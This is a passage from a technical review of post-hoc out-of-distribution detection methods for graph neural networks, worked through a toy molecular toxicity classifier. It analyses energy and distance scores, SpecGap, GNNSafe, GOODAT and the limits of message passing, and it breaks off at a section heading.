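In the toy network, distances can reveal an unusual molecule that confidence and energy miss. Without hydrogens, propane is a chain of three carbons with embedding (7, 0), and tetradecane is a chain of 14 carbons with embedding (40, 0). Tetradecane's non-toxic logit is 40, so its confidence is practically 1 and its energy is −40, and both scores indicate that it is strongly ID. But if propane is the closest stored ID molecule, tetradecane is 33 units from its nearest neighbor, and a distance score can flag it. Scaling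 the embeddings to length one would turn both into (1, 0) and remove this distance.

Fluoroform is a harder case because it has the same embedding, (4, 0), as ethane (two bonded carbons). If the ID population includes ethane, no score computed from the embedding or the logits can separate the two molecules.

The four scores need different information:

| Score | Class logits | Stored ID information |
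|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Yes | None |
| Energy | Yes | None |
| Mahalanobis | No | Class means and a covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbour | No | All the reference embeddings |

Setting the threshold may require ID examples even for the first two. A developer can compute the Mahalanobis means and covariance once and supply them with the model, without sharing any training graphs. But estimating them takes a fair amount of data. With 128-dimensional embeddings, the covariance matrix has no inverse unless there are more than 128 ID graphs, and the estimate is unreliable with only slightly more. For an encoder without class labels, one can use a single mean or the means of clusters found in the embeddings.

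No score is consistently the best. In whole-graph tests reported in *SGOOD* (2023), the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 74% on one dataset where softmax confidence and energy both scored 46%. But it did worst of the three on average in the node-level tests in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024). These nine tests combined three citation networks with three kinds of OOD node: nodes with altered connections, nodes with interpolated features and nodes from held-out classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID nodes, the Mahalanobis score missed 93% of OOD nodes on average, compared with 66% for confidence and 64% for energy. An uninformative score would miss about 95%, and Mahalanobis did worse than that in five of the nine tests.

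Distance scores also did poorly in a larger test. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, applied 15 post-hoc detectors to networks that predict properties of crystals, such as stiffness. These networks output a number instead of a class, so they have no class logits, and the detectors used only the embeddings. The study combined five prediction tasks, four network architectures and 15 ways of dividing materials into ID and OOD, such as treating nitrides as OOD. Across the 264 combinations with enough data, the detectors' average AUROCs ranged from 49.6% to 53.1%. The best detector, which used the cosine similarity between a material's embedding and the closest training embedding, exceeded 55% in only 13.5% of the combinations. As Yu and colleagues point out, regression networks don't need to arrange their embeddings by class. Distances might therefore work better with classifiers, so these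 results shouldn't be read as an estimate for toxicity models.

### Embedding length

An embedding's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Training tends to increase the logit for the correct class, and longer embeddings can produce larger logits, so an unusually short embedding can indicate an OOD graph. But length also depends on a node's class and its place in the graph, and an unusual neighbour can change it through message passing.

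*Refining Norms* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) presents RAGNOR, a method for both nodes and whole graphs that tries to correct for these effects. It first converts norms to z-scores by subtracting an overall mean and dividing by an overall standard deviation. It then compares each node with the median of its neighbourhood. A median limits the influence of a single extreme neighbour. For example, if three neighbours have norms of 2, 2 and 20, their mean is 8 but their median is 2. Finally, RAGNOR blends in information from nodes several edges away, which helps when a node has few direct neighbours.

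RAGNOR leaves the network unchanged because these steps use embeddings the network has already computed. Gu, Qiao and Li report that it matched or outperformed the alternatives on several benchmarks. The plain norm had an average AUROC of 50.0% in MOOD, so the corrections could help a lot if the crystal results are typical. Yu and colleagues did not test RAGNOR.

The embedding's norm can also distort the energy score. Apart from any constant term, a class's logit is the product of the embedding's length, the length of the class's weight vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A long OOD embedding can therefore produce a large logit and a low energy. In *Geometric Logit Decoupling for Energy-Based Graph Out-of-distribution Detection*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) identify this as a systematic cause of missed OOD inputs. Their method, GeoEnergy, scales the weight vectors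 of all classes to the same length before computing the energy. According to Cai and colleagues, this requires no retraining of the graph model.

GeoEnergy changes the output layer, so a developer who wants to keep the same predictions must use the original layer for classification and the changed copy only for scoring. The logits still depend on the length of the embedding. In the toy network, the toxic weight vector has length 1.12 and the non-toxic one has length 1. Scaling both to length 1 changes nitromethane's energy from −2.31 to −2.16 and leaves fluoroform's at −4.00.

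### SpecGap's spectral correction

SpecGap uses the shape of the graph, starting from its Laplacian, L = D − A, where A is the adjacency matrix and D is a diagonal matrix containing each node's number of neighbours. An eigenvector of L assigns a value to every node such that multiplying by L only rescales these values, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The spectral gap is the difference between the two largest eigenvalues. In *SpectralGap*, Gu, Qiao and Li observed that this gap is often larger or more variable in OOD graphs than in ID ones.

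Let X be the table of node vectors from the network's last message-passing layer, with one row per node, and let u be the eigenvector for the second-largest eigenvalue, scaled to length one. SpecGap replaces X with

X′ = X − gap × u uᵀ X.

SpecGap is a correction that must be followed by an OOD score. The experiments used either SSD, which is based on Mahalanobis distance, or the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around an embedding with the density around its neighbours. Both scores require reference embeddings from ID graphs.

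The researchers trained networks on 80% of the ID graphs in each of five dataset pairs, then tested them on held-out ID graphs mixed with an equal number of OOD graphs. They report that AUROC improved for all 40 combinations of dataset pair, network and score. The largest gain they highlight was for BZR and COX2, two collections of molecules. With the SSD score and an encoder trained without labels, AUROC rose from 75.0% to 98.6%. For a Graph Isomorphism Network trained with labels, it rose from 35.3% to 79.1%. The uncorrected miss rates for this pair are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests there were about 40 OOD test graphs, so a few molecules can noticeably change the result.

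It is difficult to explain these gains from the formula. Nitromethane's Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the gap is 3. With the atoms in the order C, N, O, O, one valid choice of u is (2, 0, −1, −1)/√6. The correction then changes three of the four node vectors:

| Atom | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0) | (−1, 4) |
| Nitrogen | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Oxygen | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
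| Oxygen | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Sum | (1, 6) | (1, 6) |

The pooled embedding is the same as before. This isn't a coincidence. The entries of any eigenvector of L with a non-zero eigenvalue add up to zero, so whatever the correction subtracts from some nodes it adds to others. If sum or mean pooling comes directly after the correction, SpecGap has no effect on the embedding of any graph whose second-largest eigenvalue is above zero, which includes every connected graph with at least three nodes. For the score to change, there must be a nonlinear step in between, such as an activation function, or a different kind of pooling. (A Laplacian normalised by the number of neighbours would also avoid the cancellation, but that isn't the one in the definition.)

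The correction may not be unique. Nitromethane has two independent eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 is another valid choice. That choice leaves every node vector unchanged, because the two oxygens have the same vector. A ring of six carbons, as in benzene, has the same kind of tie, so the result can depend on which eigenvector the software returns.

Gu, Qiao and Li say that the correction brings OOD graphs closer to the ID distribution, and suggest that this could make them easier to detect. However, such graphs would normally be harder to detect with a score that measures distance from ID embeddings. The reported improvements may be real, but this explanation for them is incomplete.

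SpecGap keeps the weights fixed but changes the node vectors from X to X′, so any later layers receive different inputs. To keep the original predictions, a developer would need to compute them from X and use X′ only for the score.

### Sharing scores between neighbouring nodes

When the task is to judge nodes inside a larger graph, the neighbours offer additional evidence. Wu and colleagues exploit this in GNNSafe, a node-level method. It computes each node's energy from its logits and then repeatedly averages the energies along the edges:

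E⁽ᵏ⁾ = α E⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + (1 − α) D⁻¹A E⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾.

Here E⁽ᵏ⁾ lists the energies of all nodes after k rounds, α is a number between 0 and 1, and D⁻¹A replaces each node's energy with the average over its neighbours. With α = 0.5, a node with energy −3 moves to −2 if its neighbours average −1, and to −4 if they average −5. Wu and colleagues justify averaging over neighbours by arguing that connected nodes tend to come from similar distributions.

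The basic version of GNNSafe is a post-hoc score because it changes neither the weights nor the logits. Another version, GNNSafe++, is not post-hoc because it trains the network with additional OOD examples. In nine node-level tests by Yang and colleagues, all using the same type of network, the basic version missed 49% of OOD nodes on average, compared with 64% for plain energy. It improved on energy in every test, but the size of the improvement varied. With interpolated features, the miss rate fell from 62% to 34% on the PubMed citation network but only from 70% to 69% on Citeseer.

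A simple model shows when averaging should help. Suppose ID and OOD energies follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their means are one standard deviation apart. The AUROC is then 76%. Give every node four neighbours, set α to 0.5, and assume that random variation in the energies is independent from node to node. After one round of averaging, the AUROC depends on how many neighbours come from the same population as the node:

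| Neighbours from the same population | AUROC after averaging |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 90% |
| 3 of 4 | 83% |
| 2 of 4 | 74% |
| 1 of 4 | 62% |

Averaging helps by reducing random variation, but edges between ID and OOD nodes also bring the two means closer. In this model, the benefit disappears when the share of a node's neighbours from its own population falls to slightly more than half. In a real network the benefit would usually be smaller, because message passing has already mixed the neighbours' features and their energies are no longer independent.

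In *Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2024) study this question for OOD scores in general. In a presentation of the work, Sun, Ma and colleagues warn that propagation may fail when edges between ID and OOD nodes dominate. Their method, GRASP, selects training nodes known to be ID and connects them to the graph used for averaging. The network still receives the original graph, so its predictions don't change. GRASP needs those ID nodes during detection, so it can't be used when only the network and the test data are available.

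In a node-level experiment with synthetic graphs, Cai and colleagues found that GNNSafe made detection worse. They made a random half of the nodes OOD by replacing their features with those of new classes. Because this selection didn't depend on the edges, a typical node had about as many ID neighbours as OOD ones. GNNSafe lowered the AUROC from 59.9% to 57.5% on graphs where edges were no more common within a class than between classes, and from 60.8% to 58.6% on graphs where most edges joined nodes of the same original class. So neighbours need to have the same ID or OOD status, and belonging to similar classes isn't enough.

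Disagreement between neighbours can be an OOD signal. TopoOOD, another node-level method in the survey by Cai and colleagues, measures how much the logits vary across the edges around a node, which is variation that GNNSafe would smooth out.

Averaging also spreads extreme energies to neighbouring nodes. Yang and colleagues attribute these extremes partly to constant shifts in the logits, such as the shift from (4, 0) to (8, 4). Both pairs have the same training loss, so training does not favour either, but their energies differ by 4. If a node's logits happen to be shifted upwards, averaging lowers the energies of all its neighbours.

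Their solution, NODESAFE, adds two penalties to the training loss. One penalises differences between nodes in the sum of the logits, which is 4 for (4, 0) and 12 for (8, 4). The other penalises differences in the length of the logit vector, which is 4 for the first pair and 8.9 for the second. Yang and colleagues argue that fixing this length at M also limits the energy, and they state that −E cannot exceed log C + M/√C for C classes. This bound is too tight, since for (4, 0) it equals 3.52 but −E is 4.02. Fixing the length does still limit the energy, because no logit can exceed the length of the vector and so −E cannot exceed log C + M.

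NODESAFE missed 31% of OOD nodes on average in the nine tests, compared with GNNSafe's 49%. But its penalties require training a new network, so they can't be used when the weights must stay fixed. One could instead subtract each node's average logit from its logits after training. This would turn both (4, 0) and (8, 4) into (2, −2), with an energy of −2.02. With two classes, however, the centred energy always ranks nodes in the same order as softmax confidence, so it loses any advantage over it.

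More recent node-level work also changes the training. In *What Information Matters?*, Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) introduce TIDE, which trains an encoder to keep the information about a node's label that comes from its features and connections jointly, and to suppress patterns specific to either one. They report that TIDE reduces the miss rate by up to 34% when the threshold accepts 95% of ID nodes. Like NODESAFE, TIDE must be applied before the weights are fixed.

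## What can a fixed classifier fail to show?

Fluoroform and ethane have the same embedding in the toy network, so no formula applied to that embedding can separate them. Some graphs share an embedding because of how message passing works, and no choice of weights can change that. Others share one because the network is trained only to tell the known classes apart.

### The limit set by the embedding

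Let O equal 1 if a test graph G is OOD and 0 if it is ID. The encoder computes the embedding h from G, and a post-hoc formula computes the score s from h. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, states that

I(O; s) ≤ I(O; h) ≤ I(O; G),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In their paper on TIDE, Wang and colleagues prove a counterpart for class labels: an embedding cannot contain more information about a node's label than its features and edges do.

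A similar limit applies to error rates. Running the encoder and then testing its output h is one way of testing the graph G, so at every false-alarm rate, the best test on G has at least as high a detection rate as the best test on h. The best AUROC on G is also at least as high as the best on h.

Suppose the encoder in the ring-count example retains only whether a molecule has any rings. For the ring-rich OOD population, the best AUROC falls from 86% to about 73%, because the detector can no longer flag molecules with two or more rings while accepting those with one. For the chain-rich population, it falls only from 66% to 65%. Merging graphs with the same likelihood ratio does not lower the best AUROC, so how much a particular encoder lowers it depends on the OOD population.

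Logits can lose more information than embeddings do. A two-class network might reduce a 128-number embedding to two logits, which softmax then reduces to a single free number. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that if ID and OOD embeddings overlap, scores based on logits and scores based on distances both fail.

The limit applies only to scores computed from a single embedding of G. A detector that uses G directly can separate fluoroform from ethane, because fluoroform's feature table has three rows of zeros and ethane's has none. A detector can also run the fixed network again on an altered copy of the graph. If it deletes all the bonds, each atom keeps only its own features, and the embeddings become (1, 0) for fluoroform and (2, 0) for ethane. GOODAT, which fits a mask over each test graph, also works with altered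 copies. Such methods still cannot extract more information about O than G contains, but they can separate graphs that have the same original embedding.

### Two molecules that message passing cannot separate

Decalin consists of two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond. Bicyclopentyl consists of two five-membered carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈ and 11 carbon–carbon bonds. If the feature table records only atom type and leaves out hydrogens, every carbon in both molecules has the same features.

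The one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test compares two graphs by colouring their nodes. Nodes with the same features start with the same colour. In each round, two nodes that share a colour continue to share one only if their neighbours have the same colours in the same numbers. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs. If the colours stop splitting before that happens, the test cannot distinguish the graphs.

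For these two molecules, the test runs as follows:

- At the start, all ten carbons in each molecule have one colour.
- After one round, the two carbons with three carbon neighbours separate from the eight with two.
- After two rounds, those eight split into four that are next to a three-neighbour carbon and four that are not.
- A third round produces no further split.

Calling the final colours red, blue and green gives the same counts for both molecules:

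| Colour | Colours of its neighbours | Decalin | Bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red, blue, blue | 2 | 2 |
| Blue | Red, green | 4 | 4 |
| Green | Blue, green | 4 | 4 |

Xu and colleagues, who introduced the Graph Isomorphism Network, proved that a standard message-passing network can separate two graphs only if this colouring test can. Each layer uses the same information as one round of colouring, so two nodes with the same colour after k rounds have the same vector after k layers, whatever the weights. In the toy network, red carbons get (4, 0) and the others get (3, 0), so both molecules have the embedding (32, 0).

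Any score computed from the embedding or the logits is the same for the two molecules. If every in-distribution graph were a copy of one molecule and every out-of-distribution graph a copy of the other, the AUROC would be exactly 50%, and adding layers or training data would not change it.

Adding hydrogen counts or ring membership to the atom features would not distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl either. In both molecules, the red carbons carry one hydrogen, the others carry two, and every carbon belongs to a ring. Adding the size of each atom's ring would distinguish them, but the developer would have to do this before training the network. A detector that reads the graph can check ring sizes at any time. SpecGap also uses information from outside the node vectors, the spectral gap, which is 1.24 for decalin and 1.17 for bicyclopentyl.

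Altered copies help only if the alteration is well chosen. Deleting the bond between the red carbons turns decalin into one ten-membered ring and bicyclopentyl into two five-membered rings. The test cannot tell these results apart because every carbon has two neighbours. Deleting one red carbon instead turns decalin into a chain of nine carbons, and bicyclopentyl into a chain of four and a ring of five. Three rounds of colouring separate these, so a network with three suitable layers can too.

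### Features that training discards

A network can also lose information that its architecture could have preserved. The training loss depends only on the class probabilities, so keeping a feature that doesn't help predict the class doesn't reduce the loss, even if that feature is what makes a graph unfamiliar. For instance, a mutagenicity classifier that did well by counting nitro groups could give similar embeddings to very different molecules with the same count. Cai and colleagues add that ignoring some changes can improve classification while hiding those changes from a detector.

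Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then used dogs as the OOD class. The dog embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cat embeddings, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

To estimate how much information the embeddings lack, they trained a linear classifier to separate labelled ID and OOD embeddings, then tested it on held-out ones. They call the shortfall from an AUROC of 100% the "irreducible error". In one test, on photographs from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a benchmark of classes outside the 1,000 in the ImageNet collection, the error was still above 5% for the largest network they tried, which had been pre-trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is too strong, though, because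 a nonlinear classifier might separate embeddings that a linear one cannot.

An embedding can also contain useful information that the score does not use. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the directions most useful for a given OOD dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one network, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and wildlife. Without OOD examples, a designer has no reliable way to choose which directions to use.

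Wang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about node classifiers. They argue that standard training leaves too much in the embedding, because patterns that merely correlate with the class can make an OOD node resemble an ID one. TIDE therefore compresses the embedding. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality. Compression cannot raise the best attainable AUROC, but energy and confidence scores often fall well short of that limit, and these simple scores may work better on a compressed embedding.

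### A controlled test with synthetic nodes

The synthetic graphs on which GNNSafe made detection worse come from a node-level benchmark that Cai and colleagues built to change features, edges and classes separately. Each graph has 1,200 nodes in three equal classes, with 16 features per node and about 12 neighbours. A node's features are the sum of three parts: a class mean of length 3, a "role" of +1 or −1 in a direction unrelated to the class, and random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 1 in all others.

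The researchers generated ten datasets for each of three settings, in which edges mostly joined nodes of the same class, mostly joined nodes of different classes, or ignored class. In the main comparisons, a random half of the test nodes were OOD, with one of four changes:

- **Feature shift:** the noise of OOD nodes is rotated by 45°, so its widest direction is different.
- **Structural shift:** edges are rewired so that linked nodes tend to have the same role if at least one of them is OOD. Features and numbers of neighbours stay the same.
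- **Unseen classes:** each class mean is rotated by 60° towards a new direction, keeping its length.
- **Compound shift:** the feature and structural shifts occur together.

Confidence, energy and GNNSafe used the same trained classifier. The other five methods, including TIDE and NODESAFE, each trained their own model. For the feature, structural and compound shifts, every method performed close to chance in every setting, with average AUROCs between 48.9% and 51.5%.

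Unseen classes were only slightly easier to detect. When most edges joined nodes of the same class, the shared classifier labelled 98.4% of ID nodes correctly, but confidence had an AUROC of 61.0% and energy 60.8%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID nodes, confidence missed 89% of OOD nodes, energy 90% and TIDE 91%, so TIDE's extra compression gave no advantage here.

For comparison, Cai and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the raw features of each in-distribution class, with a shared covariance matrix, and scored nodes by how improbable their features were. This simple score reached about 80% on unseen classes in all three settings, but it was near chance for the structural shift because that shift leaves the features unchanged. A second simple score, which measured whether a node agreed unusually well or badly with its neighbours, was also near chance for the structural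 shift. The signal was weak because the class means of two linked nodes in the same class contribute 9 to the product of their features, while matching roles add only 1.

The researchers also define three reference scores that use knowledge of how they generated the data: a likelihood ratio for the feature shift, a projection onto the new class directions, and a neighbourhood statistic based on roles. They report no AUROCs for these scores, but the design makes it possible to calculate how much information was available in two of the cases.

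For the feature shift, let x₁ and x₂ be a node's noise in the original widest direction and in the other direction of the rotation. The likelihood ratio increases with x₂² − x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and has an AUROC of 73%. The raw features therefore contained a usable signal, although using all of it requires knowing the rotation. Rotating the noise does not change the probability of each class given the features, and an ideal classifier's confidence would have the same distribution for ID and OOD nodes. A confidence score should therefore get an AUROC of 50%.

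For unseen classes, the old and new means are 3 units apart, which limits the AUROC to about 98%. A score would have to use both the original class and the new direction to reach that limit. The density score used neither and still did much better than the classifier.

Methods that trained their own models failed too, so these results don't show that fixing the classifier caused the failures. The density score also had an advantage because the ID features followed normal distributions around class means, which one-hot atom types do not. A layer that averages over a node and its roughly 12 neighbours gives the node's own features a weight of only about 1/13. Separate molecules don't dilute one another's features like this, so whole-graph detection could be easier.

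### Are classifiers the wrong tool?

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on ID data is the wrong basis for OOD detection, and that a better scoring formula cannot fix this. In their view, confidence and energy scores measure uncertainty about which known label is right, and distance scores measure whether an embedding is unusual, but neither kind measures whether the input came from a different distribution. For example, many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be uncertain about their labels even though they are ID. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%. Adding a distance score to a confidence score did not consistently help.

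The opposite error also occurs. BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was 96.3% accurate on ID sentence pairs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of those pairs, uncertainty scores failed to flag more than 95% of the pairs from SNLI, another dataset, as OOD.

Other image experiments suggest that classifiers still contain signals useful for OOD detection. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the gap between the largest logit and the rest is generally wider for ID images than for OOD ones. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40% between the smallest and largest semantic shifts. These results fit a weaker form of the feature-loss argument, in which a classifier can lack the features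 that separate dogs from cats and still respond differently to something that resembles none of its classes.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that extensive pre-training over many classes also generally improves detection, presumably because separating more classes requires more features. A toxicity model with only two classes would lack this advantage.

Density models can fail too, as they do on the chain-rich molecules, and a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID and OOD values follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID density gives an AUROC of 86%. A model that wrongly places the ID mean far below zero gives 92%, because it ranks larger values as more likely OOD, which is the correct order. The density score's success on the synthetic nodes therefore doesn't show that it is better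 in general.

Other researchers object to making out-of-distribution inputs the detection target. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor for a deployed network should catch the network's errors, whether or not the inputs are out-of-distribution. They call an input "out of model scope" if the network gets it wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts this view for vision-based aircraft landing. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses it to study thresholds and notes that classifiers often get even some training examples wrong.

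One of Guérin and colleagues' examples shows how far apart the two targets can be. An image classifier was 93.7% accurate on its original test images and 80.4% accurate on brightened copies. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 of each and the application designates the brightened images as OOD:

| Images | Correct predictions | Errors | Decision of a perfect OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original | 937 | 63 | Accept all |
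| 1,000 brightened | 804 | 196 | Flag all |

The detector has an AUROC of 100%, but it rejects 804 correct predictions and accepts 63 of the 259 errors. If the out-of-distribution inputs belong to unknown classes, the classifier cannot be right about them, so the detector no longer rejects correct predictions. It still accepts the errors on in-distribution inputs.

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose essentially the same target. A detector should accept every correct prediction and reject every wrong one, including every prediction on an input from an unknown class. Under this target, it makes sense to measure uncertainty about the label. They found that softmax confidence detected errors on ID and covariate-shifted images well, often better than newer scores. The best score for unknown classes was not always the best for errors on known ones, so a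 ranking of detectors for one purpose may not apply to the other.

This change of target answers some of Li and colleagues' objections. SNLI has the same three labels as BART's training data, so accepting its sentence pairs is right whenever BART labels them correctly. Similarly, the feature shift in the synthetic benchmark does not require an ideal classifier to reject anything. But every prediction for an unseen class is wrong, so AUROCs of 61% on nodes from unseen classes and 53.7% on dogs are poor results under either target. The case against classifiers is therefore strongest when new classes resemble known ones, and weaker when the classes are known but the inputs look different.

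The semantic target is a compromise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an image benchmark, uses it, arguing that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also argues that rejecting covariate-shifted images of known classes contradicts the aim of generalising beyond the training data. Averly and Chao respond that accepting all these images makes sense only if the classifier classifies them all correctly, and rejecting them all makes sense only if it gets them all wrong.

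Current detectors also have trouble with the compromise. In one example from *ImageNet-OOD*, three detectors initially scored a photograph as more ID than 99% of the OOD images. After a modest covariate shift, that figure fell to 83.7% for energy and about 61% for the other two, although neither the correct label nor the network's prediction had changed.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) objects that Averly and Chao's framework exposes the weaknesses of existing methods without offering a solution. The error target also counts lucky guesses as successes, and these will be common when there are only two classes. If fluoroform is non-toxic, the toy network's prediction is correct and a detector should accept it, even though the network had no information about the fluorines.

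Measuring errors also requires correct labels. Guérin and colleagues consider this easy because labelled datasets are available, which is true for photographs, but a new family of chemicals would first need toxicity tests. Until then, a laboratory can check whether a detector detects molecules from outside the training population, but not how many wrong predictions it would catch. The uneven results of Strømme and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity may be a useful warning of errors for one kind of toxicity but not for another.

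## How can a detector learn at test time while the network stays fixed?

Deleting every bond gives fluoroform and ethane different embeddings in the toy network. A detector can also make smaller changes to the input while the network's weights stay fixed. Suppose the detector gives every bond a strength w, so that each atom receives w times the sum of its neighbours' features. The embedding is then (1 + 3w, 0) for fluoroform and (2 + 2w, 0) for ethane.

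| Bond strength w | Fluoroform's embedding | Fluoroform's energy | Ethane's embedding | Ethane's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2.5, 0) | −2.51 | (3, 0) | −3.00 |
| 1 | (4, 0) | −4.00 | (4, 0) | −4.00 |
| 1.5 | (5.5, 0) | −5.50 | (5, 0) | −5.00 |

If ethane is ID, a strength of 0.5 gives the correct ranking, because fluoroform has the higher energy. A strength of 1.5 reverses it.

The detector can learn w by gradient descent. Software calculates how the energy changes with w, as it would for one of the network's weights, but updates only w. The value it learns depends on the objective. If the detector is trained only to lower ethane's energy, w will increase, and the detector will rate fluoroform as more familiar than ethane.

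### Learning edge strengths from training graphs

*A Data-centric Framework to Endow Graph Neural Networks with Out-Of-Distribution Detection Ability* (Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced AAGOD, which learns edge strengths more flexibly. According to Wang and colleagues, AAGOD overlays a matrix of learned values on each graph's adjacency matrix. A small neural network produces these values, so different edges can have different strengths. Training adjusts the small network on ID training graphs to widen the gap between ID and OOD graphs, and leaves the original network unchanged.

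AAGOD learns before the detector goes into use. At test time, the small network assigns strengths to the edges of an incoming graph, the fixed network processes the result, and a formula turns the output into a score. The same graph therefore always gets the same score.

*Disentangled Graph Prompting* (2026) extends this approach. A "prompt" here is a learned change to what a fixed network processes. The method has two prompt generators that change edge weights. One looks for patterns specific to each ID class, so training requires labelled ID graphs. The other looks for patterns that don't depend on the class.

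### GOODAT's masks

GOODAT needs no training graphs because it learns from the unlabelled test graphs themselves. For a graph with n nodes and d features per node, it creates a feature mask M_X with n rows and d columns, and an edge mask M_A with n rows and n columns. Multiplying the graph's tables by these masks, entry by entry, gives the kept subgraph

Z = (X ⊙ M_X, A ⊙ M_A).

The remainder, Z′ = (X − X ⊙ M_X, A − A ⊙ M_A), is what the masks remove. "Subgraph" is a loose term here, because a mask can keep part of an edge. In nitromethane, it might keep 0.9 of each nitrogen–oxygen bond and 0.2 of the carbon–nitrogen bond, which leaves 0.1 and 0.8 in the remainder. The masks for this molecule together have 28 entries, and those for a molecule with 20 atoms and nine features per atom have 580.

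The fixed network computes embeddings for G, Z and Z′. GOODAT then gives every test graph the surrogate label "ID", even the OOD graphs, and adjusts the masks to reduce the sum of three losses.

The subgraph loss is

L_s = −log q(ID | Z) + α KL(Z).

Here q(ID | Z) is an estimated probability that the kept subgraph is ID. KL(Z) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of the subgraph's embedding is from a reference distribution φ. When it is small, the embedding reveals little about the original graph. The loss is therefore low when the kept subgraph looks ID and contains little else.

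The remainder loss has the opposite signs:

L_m = log q(ID | Z′) − β KL(Z′).

It is low when the remainder does not look in-distribution. Without it, nothing would penalize the masks for leaving familiar parts of the graph in the remainder.

The separating loss, L_d, is the joint density of Z and Z′ under a two-variable normal distribution. Wang and colleagues include it to stop the kept subgraph and the remainder from overlapping. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the density also falls when both embeddings move away from zero together. For example, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the density is lower when both values are 10 than when they are 2 and −2.

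Once the masks are trained, GOODAT discards the other two losses and uses L_s as the OOD score.

### Why should the label "ID" separate anything?

Wang and colleagues derive these losses from the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping what is relevant to a label and discarding the rest. For the kept subgraph, it means maximising

I(Z; Y) − α I(Z; G),

where Y is the label. But a label that is the same for every graph contains no information. If Y is always "ID", then I(Z; Y) is zero whatever the masks keep, and the best Z is one that reveals nothing about G. So the principle doesn't explain why the method should separate ID from OOD graphs.

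Any separation between in-distribution and OOD graphs has to come from q, the KL term, or the way the fixed network responds to masked graphs. Suppose q is 0.9 for one kept subgraph and 0.6 for another with the same label. Their values of −log q are 0.11 and 0.51, so the second has a higher score. This is useful only if q tends to be lower for OOD graphs, and there are no labelled OOD graphs to train q to behave this way. An estimator that fit the surrogate labels perfectly would set q to 1 for every graph.

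The KL term can also separate graphs without using the label. In the simplest case, where the distributions have unit variance and φ is centred on zero, the term equals half the squared length of the embedding. For the unmasked toy molecules, it would be 18.5 for nitromethane and 8 for fluoroform. Sum pooling tends to give larger graphs longer embeddings, so the term may partly measure graph size.

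Wang and colleagues offer a more intuitive argument. The fixed network usually classifies ID graphs correctly, so the masks can find the substructure that supports the correct label. They argue that an OOD graph doesn't contain this substructure, or it would not be OOD. This claim is too strong, because a molecule from an unfamiliar chemical family can still contain a nitro group like those in the training data. A mask could keep the nitro group and remove everything unfamiliar, and the molecule would then get a low score.

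GOODAT can work under a weaker assumption, that OOD graphs are on average harder to reduce to something simple that looks ID. Whether this is true depends on the two populations and the network. The researchers tested different combinations of the losses, and the results varied a lot between pairs of molecule datasets. The first dataset in each pair is ID, and the values are AUROCs in per cent:

| Losses used | BZR/COX2 | Esol/MUV | Tox21/SIDER |
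|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph only | 39.10 | 55.70 | 68.89 |
| Remainder only | 73.53 | 85.82 | 68.87 |
| Separating only | 72.11 | 80.23 | 68.90 |
| Subgraph and remainder | 83.06 | 85.90 | 68.92 |
| All three | 82.16 | 85.91 | 68.92 |

On BZR/COX2, the subgraph loss alone ranks ID and OOD graphs in the wrong order more often than not. Adding the remainder loss raises the AUROC by 44 percentage points, so making the kept subgraph look ID is not enough on this pair. On Esol/MUV, the remainder loss alone does almost as well as the full method. On Tox21/SIDER, every combination gives practically the same result, which suggests that something other than the choice of losses determines the ranking. Testing untrained masks would help show whether the fixed network's embeddings already contain most of the signal that separates the graphs.

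Adding the separating loss to the other two changes the average AUROC across all ten dataset pairs by only −0.05 percentage points.

GOODAT also requires values for α and β. In a test on the molecule datasets PTC-MR and MUTAG, α worked best between 0.1 and 0.3. This range was found by comparing AUROCs, which can be computed only with labels showing which test graphs are OOD. A laboratory without these labels would have to reuse these settings or choose them another way.

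### SIGOOD's prompts

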